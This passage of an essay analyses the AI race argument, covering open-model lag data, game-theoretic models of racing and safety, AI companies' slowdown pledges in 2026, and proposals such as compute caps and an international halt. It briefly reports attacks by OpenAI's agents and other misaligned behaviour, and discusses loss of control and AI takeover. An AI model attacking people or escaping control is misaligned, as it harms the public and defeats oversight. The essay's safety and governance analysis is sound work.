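These figures contain errors in both directions. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi twelve days before it released the weights, so the company was not as far behind as its open model. But Raschka warns that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the ones that would matter in a takeoff. The figures also depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks is a mistake, since each benchmark is a product of its own era.

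Even so, the short lags are good evidence for part of Hanson's case. Competitors have copied or rediscovered one another's advances within months, and no developer has kept a decisive public lead. If progress continued at its normal pace, a three-month lead would not give any developer control of the world.

These lags are much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because they measure time rather than ability. In Raschka's data, the major open-weight models were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind at release, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64. If the leaders' progress has doubled in speed, a lag of the same length now covers about twice as much progress. At ten times the normal pace, a 93-day lag would cover about two and a half years of normal progress, but a chart of lags in days would look the same. The lag in days would grow only if the leader stopped its discoveries from spreading, or used its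 AI so much more heavily than its rivals that they took longer to reach each stage.

How much a short lag helps therefore depends on what the leading system can do before an equal appears. If it progressed at twice the normal pace, it would gain about six months' worth of progress in that time, which is unlikely to be decisive. A system progressing at ten times the normal pace might gain a decisive lead. If the equal appears because someone stole the leader's work, people may be no safer. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would deny the Americans a monopoly, but if the recipe produces an unaligned system in the United States, it would probably produce one in China too.

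## What models of a race predict about safety

Premise 3 of the race argument is that racing makes developers cut safety. If the leading developers are only months apart, none can spend long on precautions without letting a rival get ahead. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how much safety a developer would give up in that position, assuming it wants to survive as well as win. In most of these models, competing developers can end up taking more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on whether a greater danger makes developers more careful, whether extra competitors make things worse, and whether it helps developers to know how far their rivals have got.

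### A close second place

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

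A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The outcome also depends on whether each team knows no team's skill (no information), only its own (private information), or every team's (public information).

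The public case is the easiest to work out. Suppose the leading team is ahead in skill by D and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by going just below a safety level of s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ D/e.

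The leader has no reason to be less safe than it needs to be, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. When D/e is less than 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e.

| Leader's advantage in skill (D) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

An advantage of 0.25 means the second team would have to accept 25 percentage points more risk than the leader to draw level. The leader would prefer to be completely safe, but a close rival who hates losing will take almost any risk to beat it. A team can be careful without being overtaken if it has a long lead, or if its rivals wouldn't much mind seeing it win.

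Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average danger when skills are random. Here are some of the results:

| Teams | Maximum skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in all three cases. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in skill, and a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely. In the last row, skill can put a team at most half a point ahead, while abandoning safety can gain it a full point, so the team that takes the most risk usually wins.

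Surprisingly, information about skill is harmful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can only weigh average outcomes. If it cuts its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also adds a risk of x in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the risk balance at s = µ/(en), which is complete safety for two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. Once teams know their own skill, a weak one realises that it will probably lose unless it reduces safety. Once they know everybody's skill, even two excellent teams reduce safety if their skills are close.

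There are exceptions. If µ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a lower risk with public information (67%) than with private information (78%). Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and is private, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The result about information is probably the least reliable. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post from 2018, traces the race to the bottom to an unrealistic feature of such models, which is that whoever is ahead by a hair is certain to win. A tiny cut in safety can then turn certain defeat into certain victory, so it is nearly always worth making. In reality the team that is slightly behind might get lucky. The post shows that if the odds change smoothly, a developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

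(relative fall in the chance of a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

Suppose a small shift lowers the chance of a safe AI by 1% of its present value and raises the chance of winning by 2%. The shift is worthwhile only if the developer expects a rival's victory to be worth less than about half as much as its own. Competition can still reduce safety under this rule, but it no longer has to do so until the runner-up gives up. A commenter on the post adds that more information may do no harm under this rule, since full information is dangerous in the original model mainly because each team knows exactly where the cliff is.

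### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers in a race might not slow down even if the possible catastrophe were severe. In the paper's model, two players, such as the United States and China, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. This AGI can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed, which makes it closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI.

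Let V be the value of an aligned system to whoever deploys it, I the cost of building it, a the chance that it is aligned, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: aV − (1 − a)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − a)D

An unaligned system harms both players no matter which one deployed it, so the expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − a)D, is in both lines and cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever aV is greater than I, however large D is.

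If a = 50%, V = 5, I = 1 and D = 10, for example, a player who deploys first loses 3.5 on average, and one who lets the rival deploy first loses 5. Both players therefore try to be first, although each would be better off with the 0 it would get if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". With the same a, I and D, it runs from V = 2 to V = 12. If the catastrophe is ten times worse (D = 100), it runs from V = 2 to V = 102. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the V at which players start to deploy, but it greatly widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

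Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so only a first strike leads to nuclear war. More destructive weapons therefore make striking less attractive.

The effect is even stronger if each player believes it is the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. Suppose a player gives its own system a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's 50%. To that player, deploying first seems to reduce the risk for everyone. Tan calls the value of that reduction the saviour premium. In the example it is 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, enough to cover the cost of building the system, so the player would want to go first even if it expected no profit from AGI. It would be more eager the more it feared a catastrophe. This is an uncomfortable result for any careful company that races to keep a careless one from winning.

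Tan also considers two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make a developer post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make players as cautious as their joint interests require, the expected loss would have to match a penalty of 2D for misalignment, and Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. The other is to promise the runner-up a share of the prize, which would have to be about 45% in the first example above.

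The cancellation follows from the assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of failure, so waiting saves nobody. The size of the catastrophe would matter again if the rival might wait too, or if a delay gave both of them time to make the system safer.

### When rivals can wait for each other

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the case in which neither side builds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Here, a player whose rival has paused must choose between building alone and a payoff of zero. If winning is worth W and doom costs D, building alone loses on average when

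chance of doom > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make pausing the better response to a rival's pause. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. In Tan's example, a player who was sure its rival would pause would get 0 by pausing and lose 3.5 by racing, so it would pause too.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep at it, and each will settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Similarly, two developers will both pause if they trust each other to do so, and will otherwise both race. The size of the catastrophe affects whether a pause can last, but it can't create the trust needed to begin one. A commenter on the post also warns that the people in charge may value winning more than the argument assumes, because a leader could believe superintelligence would let them live almost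 forever instead of dying of old age.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model to analyse when countries would want a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If two countries are evenly matched and catastrophe is worth 0, a country that honours the moratorium expects 1 − W/2. A country that breaks it would expect 0.85 if doing so guaranteed victory. Honouring it is therefore better as long as W is below 0.3. Someone who thinks the loser of the AI race will lose everything puts W near 1 and will not find a moratorium attractive on these terms.

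According to Tan, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also found in 2025 that a large enough risk can make mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that they model players who have not started racing, whereas in a race already under way each player should expect the other to go ahead. Which model fits better therefore depends partly on how committed today's developers are to racing.

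Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, much like the top of Carlsmith's safety range, and danger begins when the leading firm goes above it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at a fraction g of the speed of a racing firm. The result depends on the danger of racing, which the paper sums up as a single rate, λ:

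| Danger of racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting joint restraint |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, and not racing at all times |

The lower limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down together, and the upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would be better off going slowly, but neither can make that happen alone if the other is determined to race. Danger deters these firms, unlike Tan's players, because a firm that slows down can lower the risk and its rival can respond.

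The model also reverses the earlier result about information. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time before it deploys a new system. A firm that breaks the truce can then build a lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range a truce may survive only if the delay is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies a race in which stopping is permanent. Firms that can barely observe each other may keep racing until disaster is certain. With clearer information they always stop eventually, though each would like the other to stop first.

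These papers reach different conclusions about information because the developers they model use it differently. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to beat it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Developers who watch and react to each other over several years are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so reports from outside evaluators on companies' unreleased models would probably make restraint easier. That might not hold at the very end of a race. Tan warns that a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

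### The prize and the hazard externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

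Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the risk from every later system. A company that goes slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. A company slows down until the value of a month no longer exceeds what the company loses by waiting that month.

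A racing company is less willing to wait than companies deciding together would be, for two reasons. First, a company that delays alone lowers its odds of winning commercial leadership, but if all the companies delay equally, their odds don't change. Second, a racing company ignores the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger added by its speed that falls on others. Companies deciding together would count that danger in full. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it needs three times as large a reduction in danger to justify the same delay.

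Gan assumes that companies value profits 0.25% less for each month they have to wait for them, and that the prize is half of everything they have at stake. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The smallest reduction in danger that would justify another month of delay is then:

| Reason to hurry | Companies deciding together | One racing company |
|---|---|---|
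| Earlier profits | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | 0 | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | 0 | 7.5% |
| Total | 0.25% | 8.25% |

The racing company needs 33 times as good a reason to wait. Gan compares this race with a common rule, a limit on the speed of research that binds every developer:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
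| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule leaves almost nothing for capability research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a long delay requires a drastic cut. A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% pushes its arrival back only from 18 months to 22. The rule is the speed that would maximise the companies' joint profits, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes them out, so it doesn't depend on any concern for the public.

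Gan also runs a milder case, in which racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Racing still adds most of the risk, but it adds 21 percentage points instead of 69.

It is less clear how much of that gap is due to the prize. In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take larger risks for any reward, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the milder one.

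One company's restraint helps much less than a rule for everyone. If only one of the three companies slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. A little restraint by one company could even make its rivals speed up if the prize were smaller relative to what each company keeps whether it wins or not.

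Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about setting an example. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, if one firm can convince the others that it will be more cautious, they should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The others need a reason to believe the firm, since it would gain by secretly speeding up again. Gan's model has the same difficulty, because its companies would break any voluntary promise to keep to the speed set by the common rule.

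Both models predict that splitting the industry among more firms increases the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, much like Tan's, is that a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market below the critical size they may also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety research.

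Models differ, though, on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through a dangerous activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown limit. In that model, the harm comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Someone who wants to merge AI companies for safety would have to show which model fits those companies better.

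Gan's most unexpected result is that open publication would end the race. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each would weigh the whole danger when deciding how fast to go. The companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without needing the rule. This requires publication to be complete and immediate. A delay gives the discoverer a head start, private research brings back the reason to race, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. If companies published only what they could no longer keep secret, they might speed up their competitors without removing any reason to hurry.

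More safety research helps less than expected while companies are still racing. If all three had to use 25% of their computing power for it, they would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but not speed.

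### What the models take for granted

None of these models can show how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is an assumption in each of them. Armstrong and colleagues define a team with no precautions as one that is certain to cause a disaster. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where it is a judgement. Gan's "catastrophe" covers any catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, not only extinction. The models are better evidence about how racing changes the risk.

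Gan's model also assumes that delay helps: a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and the model's rate of safety learning is derived from that assumption. If safety research taught people nothing, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone. The figure of 69 months can't settle whether extra time helps, because the model already assumes that it does.

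Gan sets the strength of the contest in a similar way, by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then choosing a reward for speed that makes them do so. No such reward makes 50% a stable choice if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, companies would spend more than half on capability research even without a reward for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5–10%, though those estimates are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

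All the models also assume that taking more care makes AI safer. If MIRI is right that nobody can align superintelligence with anything like present methods, a slow team would fail just as a fast one would, unless it waited for a new science. If Pope and Belrose are right that alignment is easy, even a hurried team would probably succeed. Racing matters most between these extremes, where a developer could make its system much safer by taking longer.

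Premise 3 is fairly secure if it means only that competition pushes safety below the level developers would choose together. Models with very different assumptions produce this result, though Fudenberg and Koh's does not produce it for every level of danger. The race argument needs the stronger claim that nobody who could build human-level AI would wait until they could align it. Tan's model supports this claim, but on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see and respond to each other's moves may wait if the danger is serious enough.

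Real people may not calculate as these players do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants in a simplified race. Participants' measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict who made unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and how play had gone so far. Unsafe development could persist even when it was substantially risky for the player who chose it. These findings come from exploratory analyses of an artificial game, so they are weak evidence about companies and governments, but they suggest that putting cautious people in charge of AI developers may not be enough to prevent unsafe development if those developers are falling behind.

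## Whether developers have held back, and how much slowing would help

The events of 2026 are a partial test of premise 3. By September the heads of the leading AI companies were saying publicly that AI development should slow down, while their companies kept competing. How much the companies slowed down is some evidence of how strong the pressure to race is.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals carried on. A public statement in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited this decision. Dropping the commitments did not in itself make any model more dangerous. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the company would have to make that decision at the time, when it might have a lot to lose by stopping.

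Employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, were among those asking for a slower pace. In late July, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

After the attacks by OpenAI's agents and other incidents of misaligned behaviour, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, which Perrigo (2026, *The AI Tipping Point*) credits with drawing attention to AI safety. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz,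 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The companies still intended to keep developing AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Altman accepted that monitoring models and arguing for their safety have significant costs, and said OpenAI need not wait for new laws before acting. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

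On 29 September, 17 days after endorsing a slower pace of AI development, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the Accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Anthropic went a little further on 30 November. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the 14-day waits might gain. He makes two assumptions that he considers generous: that six more generations of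 models lie between self-improving AI and the loss of control, and that nothing done during the waits advances capabilities. Humanity would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days.

### How much of this competition explains

Anthropic wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but it is waiting only 14 days itself. Its view of the danger is the same in both cases, so much of the difference is probably due to the disadvantage of waiting when competitors don't. Part of it may be that Anthropic is starting small. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and the period could grow.

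Some developers have also given competition as their reason for taking part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. His reasoning is very close to that of the players in Tan's model, who deploy because they expect their rival to deploy anyway.

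Other failures are harder to attribute to racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. A race gives a company reason to use its chips for things other than safety research, but so does the wish to make money, which a company without rivals would also have. The Accord's failure to address speed may be due as much to the White House as to rivalry between companies, since the White House has long favoured light regulation to keep the US ahead of China.

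The attacks by AI agents show that training did not produce the behaviour developers wanted, but not that developers would have got it right with more time. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. All the leading developers are in the race, so there is no unhurried developer of equally capable models to compare them with.

There is also evidence that companies compete on safety. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators the inside access that Amodei had proposed, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements with such evaluators in November. Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the waiting period, though investors may have thought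 the delay was too short to matter.

The practices that have spread most easily slow the companies that adopt them only a little. Giving an evaluator access through a laptop, for example, need not delay a model by even a day. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Huamani and Chan that such access remains voluntary and under company control until companies settle their commitments and make them public. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

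All this supports the weaker version of premise 3, that competition lowers safety. The stronger version, that no developer will wait for alignment, is still largely untested. Developers did react to visible danger while racing, which Tan's model does not predict, but so far reacting has delayed them by only weeks.

### Whether racing pays for the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that slowing down is in a country's own interest. They define AGI as a system at least as good as the most capable humans in every area, which is stricter than most definitions of human-level AI. For the sake of argument, they accept much of the case for racing: that AGI may come soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that others are racing too.

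They begin with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind (middle column below). With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The right-hand column subtracts an invented amount for the danger that racing creates, 1.5 from each country's payoff if one races and 3 if both do.

| What the two countries do | Payoff without added danger | Payoff with added danger |
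|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

With the danger included, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and by racing if its rival races (−1 against −1.5). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be right against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that any opponent is certain to race, and think cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could dissuade it, whereas racing would make it more likely to race.

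Besides the danger from misaligned AI, a race could increase the risk of people misusing aligned AI to seize power, a preventive war by a country afraid of losing the race, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of control to AI systems that each do what they are told. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who thinks alignment is easy still has reasons to fear a race. They strengthen the case for slowing down, but only the danger from misaligned AI bears directly on the extinction argument.

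In 2025 the two philosophers did not think a race to AGI had begun. The events of 2026 make that view harder to maintain, at least about the companies, and weaken the philosophers' claim that opponents can still be persuaded not to race. That claim could still be true, since the same companies have asked for limits that would bind all of them.

### Proposals for a longer delay

The best-known estimates of what slowing might achieve put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed and about 40% if they have to make a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause serious harm. Gan traces these figures to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026, rather than to the project's scenario "AI 2040". They come from the worked example behind Gan's model, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government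 caps it. Both percentages are the forecasters' judgements, so the drop of about 35 points reflects how much they think the policy would help.

The project's blog has since published a criticism of that kind of policy. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that assessors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under great pressure to let development continue, and that companies would probably continue dangerous development with the assessors' approval. Westover also compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. If Westover is right, 40% is too optimistic for the version of the policy that governments would probably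 adopt.

A limit on computing power would not depend on anyone's judgement of safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how companies use their chips, and that companies then move most of those chips from capability research to serving customers and to other research, including safety. They estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of the chips, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

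A rough calculation shows why capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power would delay it by only about a year. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. If its total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about 13 months the 15% cap will allow as much computing power for capability research as the company used at the start. To hold research back for longer, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the supply of chips. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

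The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, which it describes in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all their AI research public, so governments can see what is happening and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Several companies in several countries then advance slowly together. Governments also accept what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other.

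*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. One reader objected that the plan assumes political support. The reader argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a government that did come to fear superintelligence might take over the AI companies instead of negotiating.

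MIRI's proposal is stricter. Scher and colleagues, who work there, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the US and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. The treaty measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
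| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train as the treaty's upper limit would allow. Better methods let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so the treaty would also ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

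Plan A and the treaty treat research in opposite ways. Plan A would publish it so that nobody can gain a secret lead, which makes sense if developers can approach superintelligence safely by going slowly. MIRI expects them to fail at any speed with present methods, so it would rather the research did not happen. Amodei wants much less than either. He ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by feasibility. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible, followed by shared testing, a speed limit on self-improvement, and finally a full pause. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

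The delays on offer therefore differ enormously:

| Measure | Estimated or intended delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, repeated for six generations | Less than 3 months | Häggström |
| The US stops alone | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| Only the US and China stop | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
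| Plan A | About 10 years | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Worldwide halt | Potentially decades | Scher and colleagues |

For the two partial halts, the estimate is how long the nearest developer outside the agreement would take to catch up with the present frontier. That developer might take much longer to reach superintelligence.

### How a delay could backfire

Less careful rivals might use a slowdown to catch up. MIRI's figure of six months for the US alone looks high, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies depend partly on American progress. They train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. This would make the American lead last longer, but a capable follower could still eventually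 go ahead.

A country or company might also sign an agreement and then cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the obvious way round almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. Enforcing even a simple waiting period requires auditors who know what all of a company's chips are doing. MIRI thinks governments could find secret projects for now, because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments would watch electricity use, inspect sites and rely on whistleblowers. But as AI methods improve, a secret project would need fewer chips, so a halt lasting decades would become harder to police.

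The end of a delay could be dangerous too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development to what institutions can handle. The position could get worse if, for example, chips pile up during the halt. With computing power doubling every six months, a company that resumed after a year would have four times as much. In Gan's model, four times the computing power doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability, so developers would go through the most dangerous stretch faster than if nobody had stopped. MIRI's treaty would reduce this danger by keeping chips under supervision, but a voluntary pause would not.

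Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a ten-year delay to medical AI would mean many deaths of that kind. Scher and colleagues accept this harm, along with the loss of America's lead, a risk of leaking secrets to inspectors and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting all of these. Someone who put the chance at 0.1%, or who doubted that a delay would reduce it, could reasonably disagree.

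### What the extra time has to produce

Slowing down also means living longer with the systems that already exist, some of which may be dangerous. Let D be the danger that still lies ahead, g the fraction of it that safety research removes in one month, and u the danger from spending one more month with present systems. Another month of delay lowers the total risk if

gD > u.

Suppose the remaining danger (D) is 40 percentage points and a month of delay adds 0.5 points (u). If research removes 5% of the remaining danger each month, the delay removes 2 points, for a net reduction of 1.5. If research removes only 1%, the delay removes 0.4 points, and the danger rises by 0.1. In Gan's main case, a month of delay removes about four times as much danger through learning as it adds through exposure, but less than twice as much if the takeoff lasts only nine months.

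So the dispute over slowing depends mainly on g, the rate at which alignment research progresses over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument for racing based on the claim that g would be small during a pause. Researchers need very capable models to study, and may also need their help with the research, so slowing capability would slow alignment too. This is a serious objection to stopping when researchers have already learned most of what they can from the available models.

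The argument that researchers need stronger models is less convincing at present. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in stronger models, calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Even if researchers eventually need stronger models, a race gives them very little time with each one before the next arrives. A slow advance with long pauses would let them study both current and stronger models. Plan A roughly provides this, and it would fail only if the lessons from each level did not carry over to the next, which MIRI expects to be the case.

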